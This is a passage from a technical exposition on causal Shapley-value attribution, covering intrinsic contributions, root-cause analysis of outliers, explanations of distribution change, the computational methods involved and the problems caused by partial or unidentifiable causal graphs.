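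In the chain example, X1 has no parents and is its own noise term. The output is f = 2·X2 = X1 + 2·U, and the prediction of 6 splits into 2 for X1 and 4 for U, whichever is added first. The cause-first method gives the same values, as it does whenever the model and all the structural equations are linear.

### Intrinsic causal contributions

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, divide up the uncertainty about a target variable Y instead of a single prediction. They replace each parent in Y's equation with that parent's own equation, and continue until only noise terms are left. They then choose a measure of uncertainty, such as variance or entropy. With variance, the value of a set T of noise terms is the average reduction in variance from knowing them:

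v(T) = Var(Y) − E[ Var(Y | noise terms in T) ].

The Shapley value of a noise term in this game is the intrinsic causal contribution of its variable.

The output in the chain example has a variance of 5. Knowing X1 leaves only the variance of 2·U, which is 4, so X1 contributes 1. Knowing U leaves the variance of X1, which is 1, so U contributes 4. Knowing X2 would remove all the uncertainty, but a fifth of that uncertainty comes from X1. Janzing and colleagues show that in the linear case their measure reduces to simple analysis of variance, the standard way to split a variance among independent sources.

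The order doesn't matter in that example, but it does when noise terms interact. If Y is the product of two independent noise terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whichever comes second gets the full variance of 1, as with the target X1 · X2 earlier. Shapley averaging gives each term 1/2, whereas following the causal order would give the full variance to the later variable.

These contributions can be called causal even though nobody can set a noise term, because one can intervene on the variable itself in a way that imitates its usual behaviour. For X2, one looks up the current value x1 of X1, draws a new noise value u′ and sets X2 to 0.5·x1 + u′. Janzing and colleagues call this intervention structure-preserving because it leaves the joint distribution unchanged, whereas an ordinary randomised intervention would make X2 independent of X1. If X1 stays at 2, repeating the intervention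 produces outputs with mean 2 and variance 4, and this variance is the contribution of X2.

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to neural networks, treating them as structural causal models. It also relates the idea to Sobol' indices, an older way to split a function's variance among its inputs.

### Root causes of an outlier

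When a website suddenly becomes slow, several of the services behind it are often slow too, and engineers want to know where the slowdown started. The service with the most extreme measurement may not be where it started. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Y = X + N, where X and N are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If X is 2 and N is 1, then Y is 3. X is 2 standard deviations above its mean and Y is about 2.1 above its own, so Y is the stronger outlier. But Y's value is not unusual given X, because N is at least 1 about 16% of the time.

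Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, developed this into a method that divides an outlier score among the noise terms. The score is

S(y) = −log P( τ(Y) ≥ τ(y) ),

where τ measures how extreme a value is, for example by its distance from the average. At the start, every noise term has the value it had during the event, so the outlier is certain and the score is 0. One then redraws the noise terms one at a time from their normal distributions. The outlier becomes less likely and the score usually rises, ending at S(y). Each noise term gets the average change that redrawing it causes, over all orders.

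If we count only high values as extreme and use natural logarithms, the total score in the example is 4.08. X gets 3.01 and N gets 1.07, which fits the intuition that X was mostly responsible.

The method gives high credit to rare necessary conditions. If an event occurs only when several independent conditions all hold, a condition with probability p gets a credit of −log p. A condition that holds on one day in a thousand gets 6.9, while one that holds on half of all days gets 0.7.

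In the chain example, with Gaussian noise, the outlier score gives a surprising result:

| Quantity to divide | Total | X1 | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Prediction minus average | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Outlier score | 5.61 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

X1 and U were both 2, and U has twice the effect on the output, yet they get the same share of the outlier score. If we redraw only one of them, the output reaches 6 again only if the new value is at least 2, which is equally unlikely for both. Budhathoki and colleagues discuss such cases in an appendix. An algebra error there makes the credits seem to depend on the size of the two noise values, but the credits are equal whenever the noise values are equal. They suggest counting slightly smaller outputs as the same event. With a threshold of 5 instead of 6, X1 would get 1.75 and U 2.62. They decided against this because it adds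 a parameter to choose and because the problem shrinks quickly in larger graphs.

They tested the method on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations, using 2,000 training samples and 10 outliers for each. They created each outlier by giving one to five noise terms unusually large values. Their method ranked these root causes better than a baseline that ranked variables by their distance from the average. Removing arrows from the graph made its rankings worse, but they were still no worse than the baseline's with 40% of the arrows missing. The test's correct ranking ordered noise terms by their effect on the target, largest first. The chain example contradicts that intuition, so the test is a little unfair to the method.

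*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes an alternative to Shapley values for dividing the score. The method moves the noise terms along a straight line between normal values and the observed ones, and adds up each term's effect on the score along the way.

### Root causes of one patient's disease

Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease*, look for the variables in which a disease began. They picture a healthy system that receives a shock to one or more noise terms, which then spreads through the graph and leads to a diagnosis D. The amount to divide is

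P(D | the patient's noise terms) − P(D),

the difference between this patient's risk and the average risk. Their algorithm, Root Causal Inference, recovers the noise terms from a linear model and computes a Shapley value for each.

The method can find causes that have a large effect on a few people. Suppose a shock that affects 1% of people raises their risk from 5% to 85%. The average risk is then 5.8%, of which the shock contributes less than one percentage point. For a patient who had the shock, it explains a difference of 79 points from the average. A comparison of all patients with all healthy people would find only a small effect, which is why Strobl and Lasko report considerably better accuracy in their experiments.

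*Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (2022) criticises the use of outlier scores in medicine. An outlier score measures how unlikely a condition more extreme than the patient's would be, whereas doctors want to prevent the disease however severe it is. This criticism seems right for medicine, but a method built around predicting a diagnosis may not suit an engineer investigating a slow website, who may have only an unusual number to explain.

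Later work applies the approach to messier data. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells, but measurement error makes it impossible to recover a patient's exact noise terms. *Root Causal Inference from Single Cell RNA Sequencing with the Negative Binomial* (2023) therefore averages each gene's Shapley value over the possible values of the noise terms, and counts a gene as a root cause only if its average is positive. *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* extracts statistically independent sources from clinical data, uses Shapley values to find those that predict malignant lung nodules, and compares the top 20 with a reference list of causes.

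### Why a distribution changed

A company may also want to know why its average stock level fell between two weeks. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses the causal mechanisms as players. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its parents, p(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ). The value of a set T of mechanisms is the change in the target's average, or in another summary of the target, when the mechanisms in T are taken from the later week and the rest from the earlier one.

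Suppose in the chain example the average of X1 rises from 0 to 2, and the coefficient linking X1 to X2 rises from 0.5 to 1. The average output then rises from 0 to 4.

| Mechanism replaced first | Credit for X1 | Credit for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 |
| X2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 |

The stronger link has no effect on the average output while the average of X1 is still 0, so the credits depend on the order. The order doesn't matter if the goal is to explain the change in the joint distribution of all the variables, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are. This divergence is a sum with one term per mechanism, so no averaging over orders is needed.

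In simulations with up to five variables, where some of the averages shifted by 1 to 5, the estimated credits differed from the true ones by a total of 0.29 on average. These estimates used 500 observations and linear regression, which matched how the data were generated. Estimates from boosted trees were less accurate.

Budhathoki and colleagues also compared the incomes of men and women in the census data, using 30,718 records and treating the two groups as the old and new distributions. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. Almost all of the difference in average income came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different jobs. The contributions of education and of income's own mechanism were close to zero. The result doesn't explain why the jobs differed, but they suggest two possible reasons that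 weren't in their graph, the subjects people study and family responsibilities.

With real data, fitted mechanisms always differ slightly between two samples, even if nothing has changed. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore recommend testing each mechanism for a change and giving it zero credit if the test finds none. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the same kind of game to explain why a model performs worse on new data.

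Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the original method, object to the averaging in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*. They study online sales, where revenue is the number of units sold times the average price, and the price affects the number sold. They argue that Shapley values average over "impossible orders" and that the price should always change first. Units sold then get credit only for the difference between actual sales and the sales that the old relationship predicts at the new price. In the example above, this rule would give 2 to each variable.

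Zhou and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with two periods of 100 observations. When only the price had changed, both methods came close to the true contributions. When both mechanisms had changed, the ordered method came closer, as expected, because Zhou and colleagues define the true contributions by the causal order. They also seem wrong to call the other order impossible. Price affects sales on any given day, but customers can become more sensitive to prices before the price changes, and the original method assumes that mechanisms can change independently.

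Their practical argument is stronger. They found that month-to-month comparisons with about 30 daily observations gave unstable Shapley values. Their system covers more than 130 business metrics and made a comparison in 1.6 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original method. Much of that speed comes from computing most metrics with simple arithmetic and fitting a model only for the few causal links they add. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) also describes both options, and notes that a single causal order takes much less computation but ignores how the effect of one change depends on the others.

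### The data don't determine the noise

The main objection to noise-based credit is that the noise terms aren't in the data, and that different structural equations can produce exactly the same data from the same graph. The earlier XOR example, with two independent features and an arrow from X1 to X2, shows how much this can matter. Two equations for X2 fit the data perfectly, where U, like X1, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the observed output is 1, there is 1/2 to divide:

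| Equation for X2 | Output in terms of noise | Credit for X1 | Credit for X2's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 = U | X1 XOR U | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| X2 = X1 XOR U | U | 0 | 1/2 |

No amount of data on X1 and X2 can distinguish these equations. Budhathoki and colleagues require each noise value to be computable from a variable and its parents, but both equations meet that requirement. They acknowledge that the graph and data generally don't determine the equations, but argue that explaining a single event seems to require knowing the equations. Because the equations aren't determined, Sun and colleagues consider intrinsic contributions unsuitable for explaining individual predictions from a graph alone.

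The usual response is to assume, as Wang and colleagues did for Shapley Flow, that the noise is additive, so that Xⱼ = g(parents of Xⱼ) + Uⱼ. Regression can then estimate g, and the residuals estimate the noise. In the XOR example, this assumption selects the first equation, because X1 does not help predict X2. The assumption is partly testable, since the estimated noise should be independent of the parents. If its spread depends on them, one can use a heteroscedastic model, which multiplies the noise by a function of the parents. *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023) describes methods that recover each patient's noise terms under both kinds of model.

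Sometimes the equation comes from knowledge of the system. In their 2022 paper on outliers, Budhathoki and colleagues studied a river station in England just below the point where three rivers meet. They assumed that most of the water passing the three upstream stations also reaches this one, so they calculated its noise as its flow minus the sum of theirs. A regression would have been biased because the weather affects all the rivers. They modelled normal conditions with 3,267 daily measurements and then examined four unusually high flows in March 2019. High flows upstream explained most of them, and almost all of the one on March 16.

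Outliers are hard to analyse even with the right kind of equation, because there are few data near them to fit it. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (2024) calls existing methods statistically ill-posed for this reason. It shows that if the aim is only to find one dominant root cause, the probabilities of outcomes under interventions are enough, without the structural equations.

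Fixing the noise terms only in causal order also avoids the problem. If we can compute the noise values from the variables, knowing the noise of a variable and all its ancestors is the same as knowing the variables themselves, so the data determine the credit at each step. In the XOR example, this gives 0 to X1 and 1/2 to X2 under both equations. The choice of equation matters only when we fix a variable's noise before that of its ancestors, which Shapley averaging does in some of the orders it includes. Averaging over all orders lets a cause share in joint effects, but the size of its share can depend on an equation that the data can't confirm.

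Distribution changes are easier to explain in this respect, because replacing a mechanism requires only the distribution of a variable given its parents. This is particularly useful for categorical variables such as occupation, where subtracting an average makes no sense and additive noise can't be used.

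## Computing the values

All of these values are averages over coalitions or orders of the features, and twenty features have about a million coalitions and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The value function v(S) is itself an average over the absent features, so computing it for one coalition takes many runs of the model. With 1,000 simulated rows per coalition, an exact calculation for twenty features would run the model about a billion times to explain a single prediction.

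The usual remedy is to sample some orders at random, add the features one by one in each order, and average the resulting changes in v for each feature. Each order of n features requires n + 1 values of v and gives one contribution per feature. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. A causal graph makes the orders harder to sample, but it can also greatly reduce the number of values of v to compute.

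### Drawing admissible orders

One can sample admissible orders uniformly by choosing the first feature with probability proportional to the number of admissible orders that start with it, then repeating this for the remaining features. With features a, b and c and an arrow from a to b, two of the three admissible orders start with a, so a goes first with probability 2/3. The forward method described earlier put a first with probability only 1/2, which is why it favoured the order c, a, b.

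Computing the values is difficult because it requires counting the admissible orders. For general graphs, this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Companeetz and colleagues wrote a counting algorithm for polytrees, which are graphs without loops even when ignoring the direction of the arrows. It works well if no feature has many neighbours.

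Another method avoids counting altogether. It starts from any admissible order and repeatedly picks two neighbours in the order at random. If neither is an ancestor of the other, it swaps them. After enough swaps, all admissible orders are almost equally likely. Lee and colleagues extended this method to their weighted orders by sometimes rejecting a swap, a technique called Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Suppose the swap affects positions k and k + 1. Let M be the players without descendants among the first k before the swap, and M′ the corresponding players after it. The sampler accepts the swap with probability

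min{ 1, (average weight in M) / (average weight in M′) }.

With equal weights, the acceptance probability is always 1. In the earlier example, c has weight 2 and the others have weight 1. Suppose the sampler proposes changing the order a, b, c to a, c, b. Before the swap, the first two players are a and b, and only b has no descendants among them, so the average weight is 1. After the swap, the first two are a and c, neither of which has descendants among them, so the average is 3/2. The sampler accepts the swap with probability 1/(3/2) = 2/3, which equals the new order's probability, 1/3, divided by the old order's, 1/2. The calculation is quick because it does not involve the total over all orders.

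The sampler must run for a while before its orders have the right probabilities, but this stage doesn't require computing any values of v. Lee and colleagues measured how long it takes on several kinds of random graph with 5 to 25 players. The time grew roughly as n², well below the theoretical worst case of about n³ log n, and even very unequal weights made little difference. However, they used a loose criterion, counting the stage as finished once the probability that one player precedes another was within 25 percentage points of its target for every pair.

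They also tested the accuracy of the final values on artificial games with known answers and up to 8,192 players. A few hundred orders were enough for a small error. But these graphs were easy cases because they consisted of blocks of 16 players, with most or all blocks in a fixed sequence, so the sampler mainly had to shuffle players within each block. A graph with thousands of players and few arrows could take much longer.

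Sampling fewer orders may be enough if a simple formula predicts most of v. Lee and colleagues fitted a formula with one term for each player and one for each pair in which neither player is an ancestor of the other. In each order, a pair's term goes to whichever player arrives later, so the players' shares depend only on how often each does so. Sampling then has to estimate only the difference between v and the formula. This reduced the error for the same number of evaluations with up to 512 players, but fitting the formula with 2,048 players could take tens of gigabytes of memory.

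### Where putting causes first makes the calculation easier

Restricting the orders can sometimes make an intractable problem tractable. The clearest case is a Naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature causes all the others and there are no other arrows, as when a disease causes several otherwise unrelated symptoms. Ordinary conditional Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for these distributions, even when the model depends on only one feature. Companeetz and colleagues prove that asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time for these distributions if ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for the same kind of model with independent features. Decision trees meet this condition, but neural networks in general do not.

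C comes first in every admissible order, so its credit is v({C}) − v(∅). Once C is known, the other features are independent, so dividing the rest of the credit is an ordinary Shapley problem with independent features. Without the restriction on orders, half of the coalitions leave out C. In those coalitions, each known symptom changes the probability of the disease, and through it the probabilities of all the unknown symptoms.

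For other graphs, one can group the orders. Feature i's contribution depends only on which features come before it, so orders with the same set of predecessors form a class, and v has to be computed only twice per class:

φᵢ = Σ over classes of (share of admissible orders in the class) · [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ].

In the three-player example, b has two classes. In one order, only a precedes b, and in the other two, both a and c do.

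Companeetz and colleagues give an algorithm that finds and counts these classes when the graph is a rooted tree, where every feature except the root has exactly one parent. A feature's ancestors always precede it and its descendants never do, so only the remaining features can come either before or after it. If the tree has l leaves and h levels, including the root's, each feature has at most hˡ + 1 classes.

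This bound grows quickly with the number of leaves. A shallow tree with many leaves can have many classes, although Companeetz and colleagues say that shallow trees have few. The Naive Bayes graph has only two levels, but with 20 symptoms there are 2¹⁹ classes, or about 524,000, for each symptom. Grouping is most useful for trees with a few long branches, and Naive Bayes graphs need the separate argument above.

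The method was tested on Child, a published network about sick newborns, after some arrows were removed so that it had no loops. The resulting network had 741 billion admissible orders but only about 2,003 classes per feature on average, and an ordinary desktop computer found all the classes in less than a second. The classes don't depend on the model, so they remain valid after retraining.

Sampling was also quick, taking 1.1 seconds for 1,000 orders and 10.8 seconds for 30,000. With 1,000 orders, the estimated credits differed from the exact ones by about 8% on average, and the largest relative errors were in credits close to zero. Exact credit for one feature needs about 4,000 values of v here, only twice as many as 1,000 sampled orders could require, so the exact method seems worth the extra computation for this network. Each value was quick to compute in these tests because the model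 was a decision tree and the distribution was known.

Companeetz and colleagues also show that if the orders are sampled nearly uniformly and each value of v is nearly right, then with high probability the error in the credits is at most proportional to the sum of the two errors. Reducing one error therefore helps little if the other is much larger.

### Sampling coalitions instead of orders

Many programs sample coalitions and then fit a regression. This method, called KernelSHAP, rests on the fact that the ordinary Shapley values minimise

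Σ over S of k(S) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over j in S of φⱼ ]².

The weight k(S) is (n − 1) divided by the product of |S|, n − |S| and the number of coalitions of size |S|. The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions, and the credits must add up exactly to v(N) − v(∅). The regression gives the exact Shapley values when the sum includes all the other coalitions, and an approximation when it includes only a sample of them.

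How one draws the sample matters a lot. A common improvement is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. According to Jullum and colleagues, combining this with better weights can match the accuracy of the standard method with 5% to 50% as many coalitions.

Asymmetric values need fewer coalitions than symmetric ones. If the features form successive groups, a feasible coalition can include features from a group only if it contains all the earlier groups in full. The bike-rental example has groups of one, two and four features, so 20 of its 128 coalitions are feasible. For the census data, with groups of four and eight, the number falls from 4,096 to 271. Olsen points out that the size of the largest group mostly determines the amount of computation.

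However, running the same regression on only the feasible coalitions can give the wrong values. Suppose X1 must come before X2 and X3, and v is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The precedence value gives 0 to X1 and 1/2 to each of the others, while the regression gives −1/3 to X1 and 2/3 to each of the others. A small game like this one is a quick test of whether software for asymmetric values averages over orders correctly. Pairing each coalition with its complement fails too, since the complement of a feasible coalition usually includes a feature without all of its causes. The shapr package turns pairing off for asymmetric values.

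### Interventions that make no difference

Causal Shapley values count every order of the features, so they use all the coalitions, but many coalitions have the same value. If X1 affects the outcome only through X2, setting X1 makes no difference once X2 is set. Parafita and colleagues' algorithm avoids repeated work by removing these redundant features from each coalition and running the causal model only if it hasn't already computed the value of the features that remain.

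*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* goes further and sorts all the coalitions into classes without listing them one by one. It first drops features that cannot affect the outcome Y, since their credit is 0, and then uses three definitions:

- The basis of a coalition S contains the members of S that have a directed path to Y without passing through another member of S.
- The closure of S contains every feature whose directed paths to Y all include a member of S. Members of S count as being on their own paths.
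- A coalition is irreducible if it is its own basis.

Every coalition between a basis and its closure has the same value. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, the eight coalitions fall into four classes, one of which contains only the empty coalition. The last three columns give the weight of each class's value in each feature's credit.

| Coalitions in the class | Basis | Closure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
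| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| {X1} | {X1} | {X1} | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| {X2}, {X1, X2} | {X2} | {X1, X2} | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| {X3}, {X1, X3}, {X2, X3}, {X1, X2, X3} | {X3} | {X1, X2, X3} | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, the credit of X2 is half the value of the third class, minus a sixth of the second and a third of the first. If X2 and X3 are copies of X1, the last three classes have the same value, and each feature gets a third of the total. A simple formula gives these weights from the sizes of the basis and the closure, so one need not enumerate the coalitions in a class.

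The algorithm starts with the full coalition, which is always its own closure. It finds the coalition's basis and removes one member at a time. Each removal gives another coalition that is its own closure, so repeating this finds every class. In the chain, the algorithm goes from {X1, X2, X3} to {X1, X2}, then to {X1} and then to ∅. With r classes, n features, e arrows and a time T for computing one value, the total time is at most proportional to r · (n + e + T).

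A chain of n features has only n + 1 classes, the fewest possible. If every feature has an arrow straight into Y, no feature can block another, and each of the 2ⁿ coalitions is in its own class. This is a serious limitation for explaining predictions, because a model's output has an arrow from every feature the model uses. The method helps only if the graph also includes features that the model doesn't use but that influence the ones it does. Parafita and colleagues reply that it is rarely wise to give a model every available feature. That may be good advice, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model. The method is more helpful for explaining an outcome in the world, since most causes act through others.

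Putting causes first never requires more than r values. If a coalition contains all the ancestors of its members, no path from a feature outside it passes through it, so the coalition is its own closure. Each feasible coalition is therefore in a different class, and there are at most r feasible coalitions.

Parafita and colleagues measured how much computation is saved by removing redundant members from coalitions. They used random graphs with up to 20 features, excluding graphs in which every feature was a parent of Y. When each possible arrow was present with probability 0.1, about 10% of the coalitions in the larger graphs needed a new calculation. In a test with denser graphs, their method was about ten times as fast as recomputing every value, and about twice as fast as just reusing the values of coalitions that had already appeared.

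The savings were much smaller with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders. The calculation took 26 minutes without any reuse and 21 minutes with the paper's method. A thousand orders pass through at most about 100,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, so the same class comes up less often.

### Searching for new classes

When there are too many classes to evaluate, it is wasteful to draw coalitions blindly, because many of them repeat a class that is already known. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* proposes a boundary sampler, which takes a limit of m evaluations and spends each of them on a new class:

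1. Draw one random coalition of each size and put their classes on a waiting list.
2. Pick a class from the list at random, favouring those with larger average weights in the Shapley formula, and compute its value.
3. Find the neighbouring classes by adding a feature from outside the closure or removing a member of the basis from it. Put any new ones on the list.
4. Repeat until the list is empty or m values have been computed.

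If the list is empty, the search has found every class and the credits are exact. Otherwise, a standard estimator approximates the credits from coalitions in the known classes. It can use many coalitions from each class because their values are already known. Excluding the evaluations, the search takes time at most proportional to m · n · (n + e).

The experiments compared this approach with two leading general estimators, LeverageSHAP and RegressionMSR, which don't use the graph. Each was run with and without the new sampler, using the same regression method, so the comparison isolates the effect of the choice of coalitions. RegressionMSR with the new sampler had the lowest error at small budgets. As the budget m approached r, the new sampler reduced the errors by several orders of magnitude, and at m = r they fell to the level of rounding error. The general estimators were still not exact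 at twice that budget.

The graphs came from a collection of real datasets, and across 156 of them the number of classes was often well below 2ⁿ. The experiments used graphs and causal models learned from the data as the ground truth, so they measured only the error from averaging. With a poor causal model, the credits would be wrong even without that error.

### Estimating conditional values

For the marginal value function, one only has to overwrite columns in existing rows of data. The conditional one needs the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, which is different for every coalition. The shapr package offers several ways to estimate it:

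| Method | How it estimates v(S) |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Averages over training rows, giving more weight to those with similar values for the features in S |
| Gaussian | Draws the absent features from a joint Gaussian distribution |
| Copula | Converts each feature to a Gaussian scale, draws the absent ones there and converts them back |
| Conditional inference trees | Sorts training rows into groups by the features in S and draws from the group that matches |
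| vaeac | Uses one neural network that has learned to fill in any set of missing features |
| Categorical | Counts how often each combination of categories occurs |
| Regression | Predicts the model's output directly from the features in S |

The Gaussian method is fast because it has a formula. If μ contains the features' averages and Σ their covariances, the absent features have the conditional mean

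μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_S,S⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S).

In the chain example, X1 has variance 1 and its covariance with X2 is 0.5. Observing X1 = 2 therefore raises the mean of X2 from 0 to 1, as before. The formula captures only linear relations. Trees are more flexible, but they need a separate fit for nearly every coalition, whereas vaeac trains once for all of them. Regression can use either a separate model for each coalition or one model that takes the coalition as an extra input.

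Olsen compared three methods on 144 predictions from the bike-rental model. Each used fewer than half of the 128 coalitions.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Average squared error (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 6.60 | 1.12 |
| Conditional inference trees | 33.84 | 1.09 |
| Regression with boosted trees | 7.35 | 1.15 |

The error in the last column is the squared difference between the estimate of v(S) and the model's actual prediction, averaged over days and coalitions. It can't reach zero, because the features in S don't fully determine the prediction. But the true conditional expectation has the lowest possible average error, so a lower error indicates a better estimate of v. The differences in error are small compared with their uncertainty, and the trees took about five times as long without clearly reducing the error.

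This score can be used to compare methods on real data, where nobody knows the true credits. Jullum and colleagues note that it can't show how close the best method is to the truth, and that errors in v may cancel out in the credits. The score is also unsuitable for judging causal values, because the correct causal v(S) usually differs from the conditional expectation. A causal estimate would then score better if it erred toward the conditional expectation.

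### Simulating interventions

To estimate a causal Shapley value, one samples the absent features in causal order. The shapr package does this one group of features at a time. If the user has specified that a group has a hidden common cause, shapr samples the group's absent features using only the values of earlier groups. If the group's features influence each other instead, shapr also uses the values of the features present in that group.

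Suppose the cosine variable for the time of year and the temperature are the only present features in the bike-rental example. The simulation then has three steps:

1. Draw the day number from its overall distribution.
2. Draw the sine variable given the day number but not the cosine, because of the assumed hidden common cause.
3. Draw the other weather variables given the day number, both season variables and the temperature.

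This simulation takes more computation than conditional sampling, because every simulated row has its own day number after the first step. A slow method such as conditional inference trees must run separately for each of perhaps 1,000 rows per prediction. Jullum and colleagues recommend the Gaussian and copula methods where they fit the data, and vaeac otherwise. The regression methods don't work for causal values, because they estimate the average output among rows where the features in S happened to take certain values.

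One can also train a full causal model once and use it for every coalition, as Parafita and colleagues do. The older approach derives a separate formula, called an estimand, for each intervention. In their salary example, age affects both education and salary, and the estimand for setting education to e is

E[ Y | do(education = e) ] = Σ over ages a of p(a) · E[ Y | education = e, age = a ].

One would then fit a model for each expectation in the formula. This is manageable for one intervention but not for thousands of coalitions, each of which may need a different formula.

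Parafita and colleagues instead fit equations with noise terms to the whole graph until the model reproduces the distribution of the data, and then simulate every intervention in that one model. They call this approach estimand-agnostic. The fitted equations may differ from the real ones. This would invalidate noise-based credit, as the XOR example showed, but it doesn't matter here as long as the graph and the observed distribution determine the effect of the intervention.

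They tested this on simulated data where they could compute the correct credits, repeating the experiment 30 times. Models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate credits. The linear model did poorly, and flexible neural networks did best. Training took at most about half an hour for the most complex graphs in the paper, and the trained model can then explain any number of predictions. Errors can accumulate, because a badly modelled cause distorts everything simulated after it. Some newer networks avoid this by generating all the variables at once.

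### What the shapr package covers

The package runs in R, and a Python version called shaprpy calls the R code. It can compute marginal, conditional and causal values, and can restrict the last two to orders that put causes first. An earlier package by Heskes and colleagues handled only Gaussian features, and another, for asymmetric values, had not been maintained for five years.

By default, shapr uses every coalition if there are at most five features. With more, it adds coalitions in batches and stops when the estimated uncertainty is small compared with the range of the credits. In one run on the bike-rental data, it stopped after 90 of the 128 coalitions. Users can also treat several features as one player, which reduces the number of coalitions and would solve the earlier problem of dates that don't exist.

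The main restriction is that shapr accepts a sequence of groups, not an arbitrary graph, so it can't represent a graph in which the only arrow runs from a to b and c is unconnected. For such a graph, one could draw the orders with the swap sampler and simulate the interventions with a trained causal model, but this takes considerably more work than calling a package.

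## Graphs that are partial, learned or wrong

Few people who want to explain a prediction have a complete causal graph to hand. How much that matters depends on the method.

| Values | Causal information the user must supply |
|---|---|
| Marginal and conditional | none |
| Conditional, causes first | a partial order of the features |
| Causal, in the version of Heskes and colleagues | a partial order, and the reason for any remaining correlation within each group |
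| do-Shapley | a full graph, including hidden common causes |
| DAG-SHAP | a full graph |
| Shapley Flow and most noise-based values | a full graph and the structural equations |

### Groups of features with no internal order

Heskes and colleagues designed their method for users who know only a partial order. The user sorts the features into successive groups, which form a causal chain graph. Arrows run from earlier groups to later ones, and undirected lines join the features within a group. The joint distribution has one factor per group:

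p(x) = Π over groups g of p(x_g | earlier groups).

For each group with several features, the user must also say why those features are still correlated once we know the earlier groups. Either a hidden common cause affects them all, or they influence each other. The effect of setting the features in S is then

p(x_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π over groups g of p(absent features of g | earlier groups, present features of g),

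except that groups with a hidden common cause leave out the last condition, "present features of g". Everything on the right is an ordinary conditional distribution, which one can estimate from data.

The derivation depends on where each intervention takes place. Setting a feature in a later group can't affect an earlier group, so we can ignore it. Setting a feature in an earlier group has the same effect as observing it, because the method assumes that no hidden cause links different groups. Within a group, the effect depends on the user's answer. The three-step bike-rental simulation described earlier is an example.

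Two examples, each with two features in a single group, show how the answer changes the credit each feature gets. The first column below uses the numbers from the chain example, with f = 2·X2. The second uses the two binary features that always match, with a model that returns X1.

| Stated reason for the correlation | Chain numbers (X1, X2) | Matching features (X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | 0, 6 | 1/2, 0 |
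| Mutual influence | 1, 5 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The data are the same in both rows, so the user can't tell from them which answer to give. When all the features are in one group, the two answers give the marginal and conditional values, and the shapr software of Jullum and colleagues uses this setting to switch between them.

When several features in a group with a hidden common cause are absent, they are still correlated, and the formula draws them jointly, but the published pseudocode draws each one independently. For example, suppose a model returns the XOR of two features that always match and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average prediction is 0, but independent draws would make it 1/2.

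### Whether the data determine an intervention

Users can't specify that a group's correlation comes partly from a hidden common cause and partly from direct influence, although this is often the most realistic description. The restriction is justified because the data generally don't determine the effect of an intervention in such a mixture.

An interventional quantity is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables together determine it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* gives an example of a quantity that is not identifiable. A hidden variable U affects both X and Y, and X may also affect Y. Two models both set X = U, but Y = X − U + noise in the first and Y = noise in the second, where U and the noise have mean zero. Since X and U are equal in the data, both models produce the same observations. But setting X to 2 raises the average of Y to 2 in the first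 model and leaves it at 0 in the second. If X is the only feature, its do-Shapley value is therefore 2 or 0, and more observations wouldn't determine which.

The same problem can affect explanations of a model's output if a hidden factor affects two features and one of them also affects the other. In the chain example, we can replace the equation for X2 with X2 = a·X1 + W, where a hidden factor makes W correlated with X1. For any number a, we can choose W so that the two features keep their means, variances and correlation. With f = 2·X2, the causal credit of X1 is 2a, so these statistics do not determine it.

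| Direct influence a | Causal credit (X1, X2) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1, 7 |
| 0 | 0, 6 |
| 0.5 | 1, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 4 |

The two answers that the software accepts give 0 and 1 for X1. Computing both is a useful check, but the true value could lie outside that range.

Every intervention is identifiable if the graph has no hidden common causes and every combination of feature values can occur. If there are hidden common causes, the ID algorithm of Shpitser and Pearl can determine whether a given intervention is identifiable. But do-Shapley values for n features involve up to 2ⁿ different interventions. Parafita and colleagues tested each intervention when it came up in the calculation and stopped if one was not identifiable, possibly after hours of computation.

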